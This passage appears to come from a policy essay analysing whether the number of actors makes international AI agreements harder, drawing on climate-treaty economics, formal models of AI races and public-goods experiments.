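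Outsiders do more damage if they can undo what the members achieve. Suppose outsiders replace two fifths of the activity that members give up. Each party's restraint is then worth 0.6 to everyone instead of 1, and the agreement needs five members rather than three to be worthwhile. If outsiders replace all of it, no number of members is enough. An agreement to delay a profitable AI product runs this risk.

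The gap makes an agreement fail if a single outsider can cause the whole harm, as with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The benefit then arrives only when the last capable party joins, whereas in the table it grows with each new member.

That can also make a large agreement easier to hold. If five parties must all hold back to avert a disaster that would cost each of them 20, none of them gains by leaving to save 2.5, and the same would be true of fifty parties. This is the assurance game again, and the agreement holds only if every party knows that its own restraint is necessary. If the world could tolerate one or two defectors, each party would hope to be one of them, as Olson said of conditional pledges. Nordhaus mentions a climate version of this problem, in which damages become unlimited above some level of emissions. Many combinations of countries could keep the world below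 that level, and he suspects that an agreement might survive one departure but not several countries entering and leaving. His main model leaves out such thresholds.

### Making it costly to stay outside

Barrett (1999) says that problems such as overfishing and ozone depletion resemble the prisoner's dilemma "in their primitive forms". A treaty can change the incentives by tying something else to membership. In the worked case, a party that joins three existing members contributes 2.5 and gets back 1, so it loses 1.5 by joining. If members also shared a benefit worth 2 to each of them, and could withhold it from outsiders, every party would join, whether there were five or 190, provided that each member's benefit did not shrink as more parties shared it.

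However, a small inducement can shrink the agreement. If membership brought a private benefit of only 1, two members would gain by continuing without a third, so the third would leave. The inducement enlarges the agreement only if it exceeds everything a member gives up by joining.

Nordhaus estimated how large the penalty on non-members would have to be in a climate agreement. Members of his proposed Climate Club would each keep their carbon price at or above an agreed target and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejected the more common idea of taxing imports by their carbon content because it would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a tax on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

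He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which of them would join at each combination of four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0 to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. With a target of $12.5 or $25 per ton, every region joined at a tariff of 2 per cent or more. With a target of $50, a tariff of 5 per cent secured over 90 per cent of the potential gains. But with a target of $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 per cent. At mid-range tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target, because most regions chose to face the tariff rather than join.

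In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join a club of rich countries with a target of $25. With no tariff, joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out, since it would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions and most of the benefit would go to others. With a tariff of 4 per cent, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off.

The tariff has an advantage over the punishments in Barrett's models. Countries that impose a small tariff generally gain from it, at the expense of those that pay, so members have no reason to relent.

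That advantage depends on outsiders not retaliating with tariffs of their own, an assumption many governments would find hard to believe. Nordhaus would amend international trade law to forbid retaliation, but the outsiders would presumably have to accept the amendment. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy. He would rather split the problem into separate, linked agreements. Nordhaus presents his results as an extended example rather than a specific proposal, and says that the dangers to the trading system have to be weighed against the benefits.

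He also tested the model on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out. He started with the countries that had accepted binding limits, and in every simulation their coalition collapsed. This result fits what happened, but the test is weak because no region in his model joins any club without a tariff. Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020) extends his diagnosis to the Paris accord of 2015, which also relied on voluntary commitments.

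The $100 result matters most for AI. States give up much more as an agreement becomes more ambitious, while the harm done by a given tariff stays the same. A modest penalty might be enough to get states to accept a testing standard, but a state that expects AI to decide its economic or military future could accept almost any tariff to avoid a halt. The penalty would have to be the loss of something closer in value to what the state was giving up, such as the advanced chips it needs to build AI.

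### Tipping

Some benefits of membership grow as more parties join. If players mock anyone who wears a helmet, the first to wear one has a hard time, but the mockery fades once half the league wears them. Similarly, if countries agree to recognise one another's safety tests, approval is worth more to a company when more countries accept it.

Suppose the worked case includes such a benefit, worth 0.25 to each member for every other member. With three members, a fourth would gain 0.75 from it, which is less than the 1.5 that joining costs, so the agreement stays at three. But once seven parties have joined, an eighth would gain 1.75, which is more than joining costs. The ninth would gain even more, and so on until everyone has joined. The agreement is therefore stable either with three members or with everyone, and to get from the first to the second, somebody has to persuade or pay four more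 parties to join at the same time.

More parties can make cooperation easier here. With only five parties, the agreement can never reach the seven members it needs, so it stays at three. With 190, it can reach seven and then grow to include everyone. The diffusion view overlooks this possibility. However, this outcome requires a benefit that keeps growing as members join, and few benefits would grow at the same rate all the way to 190.

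*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) analyses situations where each party's risk depends on everyone's precautions. If each party expects the others to neglect theirs, all may invest too little. The paper describes when a group can tip the situation from this outcome to the good one, and calls the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition. This suggests looking for the few AI actors whose participation would change the incentives of the rest. They may not be the ones most eager to sign.

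Nordhaus's club doesn't rely on tipping. He calculates that, with a 2 per cent tariff, the benefits of being the only member add up to $98 billion a year across all regions, and the costs of being the only outsider to $102 billion. So the trade incentive is about as strong for the first member as for the last. But a sole member would be putting a tariff on imports from the entire world, which is when retaliation is most plausible. If outsiders did retaliate, the first members would suffer most and each further member would make joining safer, so the club would probably need a critical mass after all.

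### The case for small clubs

In *Minilateralism* (2009), Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and instead invite only the smallest number needed to have the largest possible impact on a problem. This arrangement is known as a minilateral club. He put the number at about 20 for trade, because G20 members account for 85 per cent of the world economy, and about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters emit 75 per cent of greenhouse gases. He put it at 21 for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty.

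These figures estimate how many parties an agreement needs, but not how many would stay in it. Each of the 20 largest polluters would still gain by quitting while the other 19 cut their emissions, and in the models of Barrett and Nordhaus most of them would leave. A small club makes bargaining easier, but its members still need a reason to stay. Naím repeated the proposal in a 2013 article for the Carnegie Endowment about the disappointing record of the G20, one of the groups he had suggested.

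Small groups can also work inside large institutions. Miles Kahler, whom *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits with coining the term "minilateralism", examined how in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), drawing on negotiations over trade, the law of the sea and the ozone layer. In postwar trade talks, the main buyers and sellers of a product often bargained over its tariff, and the other members then received the same terms. In a later round, a group of farm exporters called the Cairns Group negotiated as a bloc. These arrangements limit the burden of bargaining, which Olson expected to grow with membership, while leaving the institution open to everyone.

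### Objections to them

Countries outside a club may see no reason to respect rules they had no part in writing. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009) criticised Naím and his fellow bloggers for all but ignoring questions of norms and legality. According to Kahler, the United States favoured broad institutions after 1945 partly because it believed narrower deals gave strong states leverage over weak ones and made conflict more likely. Legitimacy also has practical value because an AI agreement might need outsiders to admit inspectors or report where chips have gone.

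Naím expected excluded countries to call his approach undemocratic. He replied that a club should admit any country willing to follow its rules, and that a small agreement could be the foundation for a more inclusive one. His reply addresses the complaint about exclusion better than it addresses the complaint about who writes the rules. A club could also let later members renegotiate some of its terms, but that would bring back some of the bargaining it was set up to avoid.

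A club may also weaken the institutions around it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Making Sense of "Minilateralism"* observes that flexible groups often replace traditional bodies rather than add to them, and that many are voluntary, not legally binding. A government could join several undemanding AI clubs and point to its memberships when others proposed a stricter treaty. Defenders of clubs can answer that the stricter treaty was often unattainable, as Naím believes of most global negotiations since the mid-1990s.

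Rival clubs are a more serious problem for any agreement that relies on penalties. Nordhaus assumes only one climate treaty to join, partly because allowing several would make his calculations unmanageable. If the United States and China each led an AI club, each could penalise the other's members, and undecided states could join whichever club had looser requirements. But if each club could discipline its own members, the two would need only one agreement between them. The rivalry would do less harm if both leaders feared the same disaster than if each wanted the other's members as customers.

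Outsiders can also supply those who defect. Global Americans' *It's a multipolar world after all! (It's just not a multilateral one.)* argues that the spread of power has made global consensus unreachable and has also weakened regional leaders, because smaller states can turn to outside powers for alternatives. In the worked case, a club that withheld chips worth 2 from non-members could attract everyone. If an outside supplier offered inferior chips worth 1, a party that stayed out would lose only 1, less than the 1.5 it saves by not joining, and the large agreement would break down. The more states that could make such chips, the more likely one of them will sell them.

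The club could invite the potential suppliers to join or penalise anyone who buys from them. Either might work while there are few suppliers, which is why proposals for AI clubs tend to focus on chips. But the club would then have to include states that Naím's method leaves out, since a country with no interest in building dangerous AI may still be willing to sell the hardware for it.

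## Formal models of AI races

The treaties and clubs in the previous section call for each party to contribute to a shared benefit. A race adds a prize for finishing first, so a party that holds back may lose to one that doesn't, and the distance to the nearest rival matters.

### Racing without an agreement

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of how competition might lead AI developers to skimp on safety. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers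 took.

The parameter *μ* determines how much skill matters relative to skipping precautions. If *μ* is 1, a team that abandons all its precautions gains as much ground as the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams. If *μ* is 6, it gains a sixth of that gap.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

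Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium depends on whether the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Suppose nobody knows anything, and one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But its own AI is now more dangerous by *ε*, which matters only if it wins, and its chance of winning is about 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

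*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. An extra rival reduces each team's expected loss from cutting corners, because each team is less likely to be the one whose AI gets built, but it does not increase the benefit.

The risk rises more slowly as the number of teams grows. With the same values, a third team adds about 17 percentage points, while going from ten teams to twenty adds five. The formula depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 run the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. One more team can also make a safe race risky. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 3, up to six teams take full precautions without any agreement, but a seventh brings the risk to 14 per cent.

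When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second. If the lead is Δ, the leader can keep its safety level as high as Δ/*e*. If it went higher, the second team would gain by dropping enough precautions to overtake it. The average lead is *μ*/3 with two teams and *μ*/6 with five, so a race with more teams is usually closer and more dangerous. But a newcomer that enters in third place or lower doesn't change the lead or the leader's safety level. Of the model's results, this is the closest to the view that it matters who the actors are rather than how many there are.

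The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Teams | *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 3 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 2 | 67% | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Only its own | 5 | 83% | 16.7% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 2 | 67% | 15.7% | 8.1% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 83% | 33.5% | 18.7% |

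Five teams are safer than two in only one case, when each team knows its own capability and *μ* is 6. Less capable teams then take risks to compensate, while more capable ones don't need to. With an enmity of 0.5, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5 when there are two teams, or at least 3 when there are five. So a team of a given capability is more tempted to skip precautions when there are five. But the most capable team wins, so there is danger only if every team falls below the cutoff.

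When *μ* is 6, two teams are both below 1.5 about 6 per cent of the time, and five teams are all below 3 about 3 per cent of the time. In those cases, the winner causes a disaster with an average probability of one third if there are two teams and one sixth if there are five. The overall risk of disaster is therefore 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, as shown in the table. When *μ* is 3, five teams are always below their cutoff of 3, and the risk is higher with five teams than with two. The risks are equal when *μ* is about 3.8.

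The table also shows that teams usually take more risks when they know more. This complicates the case for transparency, since members of an agreement need to see whether the others are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues mention that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust. But information about compliance is different from information about progress, and an inspector might be able to confirm that a company has followed a safety rule without revealing how close it is to the lead.

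These percentages measure how dangerous the race would be without an agreement, not how hard it would be to reach one. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, saying that friendlier teams could consider them when the race is particularly dangerous. Five teams facing an 80 per cent chance of disaster arguably have more reason to negotiate than two teams facing a 50 per cent chance.

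The model can still show how hard an agreement is to keep if we calculate what a team would gain by breaking it. Suppose *e* and *μ* are 1, no team has any information, and every team has promised full precautions. With two teams, each can expect a payoff of 0.5 if both keep the promise. A team that secretly cheats does best by dropping about a fifth of its precautions, which raises its payoff to 0.54. If the agreement collapsed, it would get 0.25. With five teams, a team can expect 0.20 if everyone keeps the promise, up to 0.36 if it cheats, and 0.04 if the agreement collapses. The agreement is harder for the larger group to keep in this case, because a team in the pair would risk losing 0.25 to gain 0.04, while a team in the group of five would risk losing 0.16 to gain about 0.16.

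This result supports the diffusion view, but it comes from a hard case. If *e* is 0.5 and *μ* is 3, no team would gain by cheating, whether there are two teams or five. The model also gives every newcomer the same enmity and the same chance of being the strongest team. A small company that enters the AI industry years behind the leaders has a lower chance of being the strongest, and its enmity may differ too.

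### One optimist is enough

Large numbers of actors can cause trouble even when, unlike Armstrong's selfish teams, they want only what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one makes a more favourable estimate and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

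They call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose an action is harmful, each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

In their main example, a single actor makes this mistake about 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50 per cent. The average estimate may be accurate, and probably gets more accurate as the group grows, but the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens.

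Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a possible real case. By the late 1970s, four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

The same formula applies to an agreement that any one actor can wreck. If each actor has an independent 5 per cent chance of defecting, the chance that at least one defects is 9.8 per cent for two actors, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. The formula also applies when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty needs all twenty states to ratify it and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the treaty has a 64 per cent chance of failing.

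If the treaty instead takes effect once 17 of the 20 have ratified, the chance that holdouts block it falls to under 2 per cent. This rule would suit a reporting standard, but not a ban that has to bind every capable actor.

The 64 per cent figure also depends on the actors deciding independently, which is a strong assumption for AI companies that read the same research and hire from the same universities. If the twenty actors fall into four blocs whose members always judge alike, the chance of at least one defection is 19 per cent. If all twenty think alike, the chance falls back to 5 per cent, but all twenty would then defect together, which is far less likely when they decide independently.

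An actor also has to be able to carry out a decision to defect. Suppose fifteen of the twenty need chips from a supplier that cuts off anyone who breaks the agreement. Only the other five can defect successfully, so the chance that someone does falls from 64 per cent to 23 per cent, even though just as many actors want to defect. If the supplier misses one attempt in ten, the chance rises to about 28 per cent.

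Actors also probably differ in how likely they are to defect. Suppose that in a group of five, four have a 1 per cent chance of defecting and one has a 50 per cent chance. The agreement fails about 52 per cent of the time. Adding twenty more cautious actors would raise that to 61 per cent, whereas making the reckless one as cautious as the rest would reduce it to 5 per cent. In a group like this, negotiators should worry more about the reckless member than about the number of members.

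*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that the curse assumes rather naive actors. In its example, several researchers are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper. A thoughtful researcher would notice that her decision matters only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others probably think publication is harmful, so she should doubt her own judgement. But if everybody reasons this way and stays silent, she can no longer infer the others' views from their silence, and she loses that reason for doubt. In equilibrium, researchers with a favourable impression publish only some of the time, or about 15 per cent of the time if there are fifteen researchers whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time.

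How the risk changes with the number of researchers depends heavily on whether they are naive or thoughtful. If naive researchers follow their own impressions, a harmful paper gets published 58 per cent of the time with three researchers and 99 per cent with fifteen. For thoughtful researchers, the post's formula gives 44 and 43 per cent. With other values, the risk may rise or fall as the group grows.

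Bostrom and colleagues had made a similar point. They doubt that many people reason so carefully, and suggest simpler rules, such as holding a vote. If five actors each have the 16 per cent chance of error from their main example, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one acts wrongly but only about a 3 per cent chance that a majority votes wrongly. Adding competent and independent members makes a mistake less likely under majority rule.

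However, a vote works only if the losers accept it, which already requires an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues consider five countries, one of which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and they doubt whether the other four should let it vote. All these remedies are also difficult to apply to AI, because they require actors to distrust their own optimism for the common good, and a company that expects to make a fortune from a release has an obvious motive to trust its optimism.

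### Scoring the number of actors

*The Tragedy of Productivity* tries to compare the difficulty of AI governance with that of other problems. Its Tragedy Index rates each problem on five conditions: the number and variety of actors, the harm they do to one another, how strongly defection dominates, how much everyone loses when cooperation fails, and how hard an agreement would be to enforce. A low rating is worth 10, a medium one 100, a high one 1,000 and an extreme one 10,000. The index is the geometric mean of the five ratings.

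Transformative AI, meaning systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, receives two high ratings and three extreme ones, for an index of 3,981. Security competition in the nuclear age gets 1,000. The two differ most in the number of actors, which the paper rates high for AI and low for nuclear weapons.

The paper gives no count to support the high rating. It lists laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities, and says the number is large and growing. Its nuclear example of a low number is a security relationship between two states. The paper therefore includes nearly everyone who works on AI, but only the main rivals among those who could build a bomb. Comparing frontier developers and their governments with nuclear powers would be fairer, and would probably give AI a low or medium rating.

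If the number of actors is rated low, the AI index falls to 1,585. If enforcement is also rated high, as the paper rates it for nuclear weapons, rather than extreme, the index falls to 1,000 and the two problems tie. The result for present-day AI is even less robust. The paper reports an index of about 1,000, but its ratings and formula give 1,585. Changing only the rating for the number of actors to low gives 631, which puts present-day AI below nuclear weapons.

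The ranking therefore follows from the author's ratings rather than from data about AI or nuclear weapons. The paper calls the index a heuristic, useful for systematic comparison rather than precise measurement. But a comparison that one debatable rating can reverse isn't very useful either. AI may well be harder to govern than nuclear weapons because software is easier to copy and hide than uranium, but the index adds nothing to that argument.

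Its other cases also give little support to the idea that the number of actors is decisive. Bank runs are rated extreme for number of actors, since they may involve millions of depositors, and they have the same index as nuclear weapons. Yet deposit insurance largely ended runs by insured depositors without reducing their number, because it removed their reason to panic.

The paper also presents a proof that cooperation must fail under its five conditions, even with only two actors. This result depends mainly on the assumption that defecting is always advantageous.

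### When everyone fears the same disaster

Several authors reject that assumption for the most advanced AI. In an ordinary arms race, the side that pulls ahead usually becomes safer, at least for a time. But if the winner of an AI race might lose control of its AI, and everyone might die as a result, cutting corners to pull ahead could leave it less safe than staying behind. Katja Grace, the lead author of a large survey of AI researchers, made a similar argument informally in a 2023 *Time* article, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites her on the danger that humanity as a whole could lose control, which sets AI apart from earlier arms races.

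Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states are rational and put their survival first, and that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that under these assumptions, which seem to favour a race, racing would be extremely dangerous for the United States because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy. A state that cares most about survival should then prefer mutual restraint to winning. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

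The argument is weaker if governments don't share the fear. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who lack concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They quote President Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes in the prize but not the danger still faces a prisoner's dilemma, however great the danger really is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how much states must fear a loss of control before they choose to pause. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after pausing has a safe superintelligence, while one that wins after racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the other state receives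 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of *C*. Unlike in Armstrong's model, this loss can be much worse for a state than a rival's victory.

Who wins also depends on the gap in capability between the states and on technological uncertainty, *σ*. When *σ* is small, even a slight advantage is nearly decisive. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so a "pause" in this model is closer to a slow, completely safe programme than to a halt.

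Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1). The formulas then give three outcomes:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, each state does better by racing whatever the other does.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

In this setting, restraint becomes possible once a loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would put *C* far higher than that, but a government that expects a loss of control to mean an expensive accident would not.

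The thresholds fall if the outcome is less certain or the prize is smaller. Raising *σ* to 0.2 reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2, and lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces them to 0.8 and 5.9. The prize is smaller if winning doesn't bring a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. They also mention analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If either is right, less fear would be enough to stop a race.

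Two unequal states are sometimes harder to restrain than two equal ones. Suppose one state leads by enough to win 88 per cent of the time when both move at the same pace. With *C* at 2, two equal states could both hold back. In the unequal pair, the leader holds back but the laggard races, because racing while the leader holds back raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 per cent to 38 per cent. The laggard would hold back only if *C* were at least 3.6. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". It means that a dominant actor cannot always prevent a race by setting a good example. It is relevant to diffusion because newcomers to AI will usually start as laggards.

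### How many can share a fear

Roussel and colleagues justify their two-state model by noting that computing power and talent are concentrated. They expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium, and cite Armstrong's paper as the reason. That paper is weak support because Armstrong and colleagues studied races without agreements, and found that more teams can sometimes make the race safer.

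The question can be tested by extending the newer model. Suppose there are *n* equally capable states, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 as before, and the same rule decides who wins. If all the others pause, they are equivalent to one large rival, which would win with probability 1 − 1/*n* if the remaining state also paused. Pausing is the best reply when

*C* ≥ 5.18 × (1 − 1/*n*) − 1.

The threshold is 1.6 for two states, 3.1 for five, 3.7 for ten and 3.9 for twenty. With more states, each has a smaller chance of a safe win, so it gives up less by gambling. This supports what Roussel and colleagues expected. If *C* is 2, a pause could hold between two states but not among five. However, the threshold never rises above 4.2. Beyond that level of fear, a state that is sure the others will pause should pause too, however many there are.

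No state can be that sure, because small doubts about each rival add up, as they did in the extension of Abraham and colleagues' model. How much these doubts weaken the case for pausing depends on *C*. Suppose again that each state is 95 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest. At a *C* of 4, up to nine equal states would still do better to pause, but adding a tenth, with nothing else changed, would make racing the better choice for each. At a *C* of 5, pausing is the better choice for any number of states. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right within this model. Adding states can end a pause that a smaller group could have kept when fear is moderate, but if fear is strong enough, each state has reason to hold back even though it expects a few others to defect.

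Those calculations assume that states are equals and decide independently, which is not true of real states. They also assume that all states fear the disaster equally. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is growing, citing an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are signs of concern, but signing a declaration is easy for a government, and none of them shows whether any government puts *C* at 1 or at 5. Experiments can show only how people behave when someone else has set the stakes.

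Even when it is rational for each state to hold back, at least one may still race. With twenty states and a *C* of 5, the chance of this is 64 per cent. A lone racer would win about 19 per cent of the time and lose control in 15 per cent of those cases, so it would cause a disaster about 3 per cent of the time. The risk is this low only because the nineteen others are still competing and one of them usually finishes first. If they had stopped entirely and nobody could stop the racer, it would be sure to win and the risk would be the full 15 per cent. A complete halt among many states therefore requires some way to stop a defector, however frightened the others are.

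## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In the models in the previous sections, each party works out what serves it best and does it, but people in experiments often don't. Economists have studied the difference mostly with the public-goods game, in which each member of a group receives some tokens and divides them between a private account and a shared one. A token in the private account is worth 1 to its owner, while a token in the shared account is worth a smaller amount, *m*, to every member. (The shared account is the undiluted good from the theory of group size.) If everyone knows how many rounds remain, a selfish and fully rational player never contributes. Yet people typically start by contributing about half their tokens or more, and give less as the game goes on.

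### Adding members to a group

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports on 87 of these games, played by 1,908 students at two American universities. The groups had 4, 10, 40 or 100 members, and each member received 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. Most rounds lasted several days. Most students earned course credit instead of money, because paying groups of 100 would have been expensive.

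In *Cooperation in small groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) suspected that earlier experiments had missed a harmful effect of group size because they rarely used groups smaller than four. They ran ten-round games with 364 students at the University of Nottingham, who earned about £12 each. The table shows the average share of tokens that members contributed in the two sets of games.

| Group size | 1994, *m* = 0.30 | 1994, *m* = 0.75 | 2015, *m* = 0.30 | 2015, *m* = 0.75 |
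|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | – | 72% |
| 3 | – | – | – | 55% |
| 4 | 18% | 43% | 11% | 65% |
| 8 | – | – | 23% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 44% | – | – |
| 40 | 44% | 39% | – | – |
| 100 | 40% | 38% | – | – |

When *m* was 0.30, larger groups generally contributed more in both sets of games. When *m* was 0.75, group size made no clear difference in the 1994 games, but in the 2015 games groups of eight contributed much less than pairs.

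The difference between pairs and groups of eight is probably not due to chance, but the order of the sizes in between may well be. *Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2012), an earlier version of the study without the groups of eight, reported a pattern that looked U-shaped, with contributions highest in pairs and lowest in threes. In the later version, the difference between threes and fours was not statistically significant.

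With *m* at 0.75, groups of every size started at about the same level, between 71 and 77 per cent, but the larger ones declined faster. Size therefore made cooperation harder to keep up. One explanation that Nosenzo and colleagues discuss is the "bad apple" hypothesis. Many people cooperate only as long as others do, so one persistent free-rider can start a decline, and a larger group is more likely to include one. Another explanation is that members of a small group have more reason to think their own free-riding will discourage the others from cooperating.

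These explanations leave the results for *m* = 0.30 unexplained, because bad apples should spoil those groups too. Isaac and colleagues suggest that players contribute partly as a signal to the rest, and that they consider how much the rest would have to do for the signal to pay off. A player who contributes one token loses 1 − *m* on it. To come out ahead of a group in which nobody contributes, that player needs the others to contribute more than

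(1 − *m*)/*m*

tokens between them. When *m* is 0.30, that is about 2.3 tokens. In a group of four, each of the other three would have to contribute 0.78 of a token on average. In a group of 100, each of the others would have to contribute only about 0.02. When *m* is 0.75, the others need to supply only a third of a token between them, so even a group of four can easily do it and there is less for a larger group to improve on.

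This account also explains one of the more surprising results. In groups of 40 with *m* at only 0.03, contributions fell to the low levels seen in groups of four with *m* at 0.30. In both cases, each of the other members has to contribute about 0.8 of a token for every token the player contributes. But the account also predicts that larger groups should do at least slightly better when *m* is 0.75, and they did not.

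### When newcomers dilute the benefit

Down each column of the table, *m* stays the same as the group grows, so newcomers don't reduce the return to existing members. Comparisons across the columns show what happens when they do. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups did worse if each member's return fell. In the 1994 games, a token was worth 3 in total both to a group of four with *m* at 0.75 and to a group of ten with *m* at 0.30. The group of four contributed 43 per cent and the group of ten contributed 26 per cent, which is the effect Olson described.

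The harm from dilution seems to fade as groups get larger. Dilution did harm when a group grew from four to ten, but apparently not when it grew from 40 to 100. With each member's return per token (*m*) at 0.75 in a group of 40 and 0.30 in a group of 100, a token was worth 30 in total to either group, and the groups contributed 39 and 40 per cent respectively. Similarly, in the theory of repeated dealings, dividing a fixed return among more members raised the patience they needed only up to a limit.

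*Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, a 2015 paper by Barcelo and Capraro, tested the same idea with people who played only once, over the internet. In a public-goods game where each player had ten cents to contribute and *m* was fixed at 0.5, groups of 40 cooperated more than groups of four. In a second game, where the benefit of full cooperation did not grow with the number of cooperators, the larger groups cooperated less. The stakes were tiny, as in most of these experiments.

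Missed rounds affect how much we can infer about AI from the 1994 games. If a student failed to log in for a round, the computer recorded a contribution of zero. This happened for 35 to 45 per cent of decisions in the later rounds in groups of 100, and for as many as 60 per cent in groups of four with the lower return. Some of the difference between small and large groups is therefore due to how many students took part. But three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single sitting contributed even more than the groups playing for credit, and larger groups had the same advantage in the Nottingham games, where no rounds were missed.

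The other feature is that players know when the game will end. Isaac and colleagues ran some games for 40 or 60 rounds, with groups of ten, cash payments and *m* at 0.30. Contributions fell from 57.5 per cent to 6.8 per cent in the 40-round games, and from 51 per cent to 19.2 per cent in the single 60-round game. They declined more slowly in the longer games, which suggests that players were responding to the number of rounds left rather than learning from earlier rounds. Cooperation among AI companies may decline in the same way if they expect somebody to win the race soon, whether there are three companies or ten.

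### Groups of hundreds

The benefits of cooperation often level off. For example, once enough people have given blood after an accident, another donor adds nothing. Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, found that middle-sized groups cooperated most in such a game, with a peak at groups of 15, although the benefit had levelled off at ten cooperators.

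Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, tried to find that peak again. They recruited 200 Spanish volunteers, each of whom was to play eight times, in groups from 40 members down to 5. A player who cooperated gave up 10 points and added 5 points to everyone's payoff, including their own, until either 10 or 20 members had cooperated. They found no peak: the odds that a player cooperated rose steadily with group size, and were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of 5. Whether the benefit levelled off at 10 or 20 cooperators made no difference.

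This is weaker evidence for large groups than it seems. Only 107 volunteers played every session, although those who dropped out had cooperated about as often as the rest. More seriously, everyone played in the group of 40 first and the group of five last, about four months later, so players may have lost interest in cooperating over time. They didn't learn one another's choices until the end, which rules out one common reason for cooperation to decline, but not boredom. Also, about half the players never cooperated in a group of any size.

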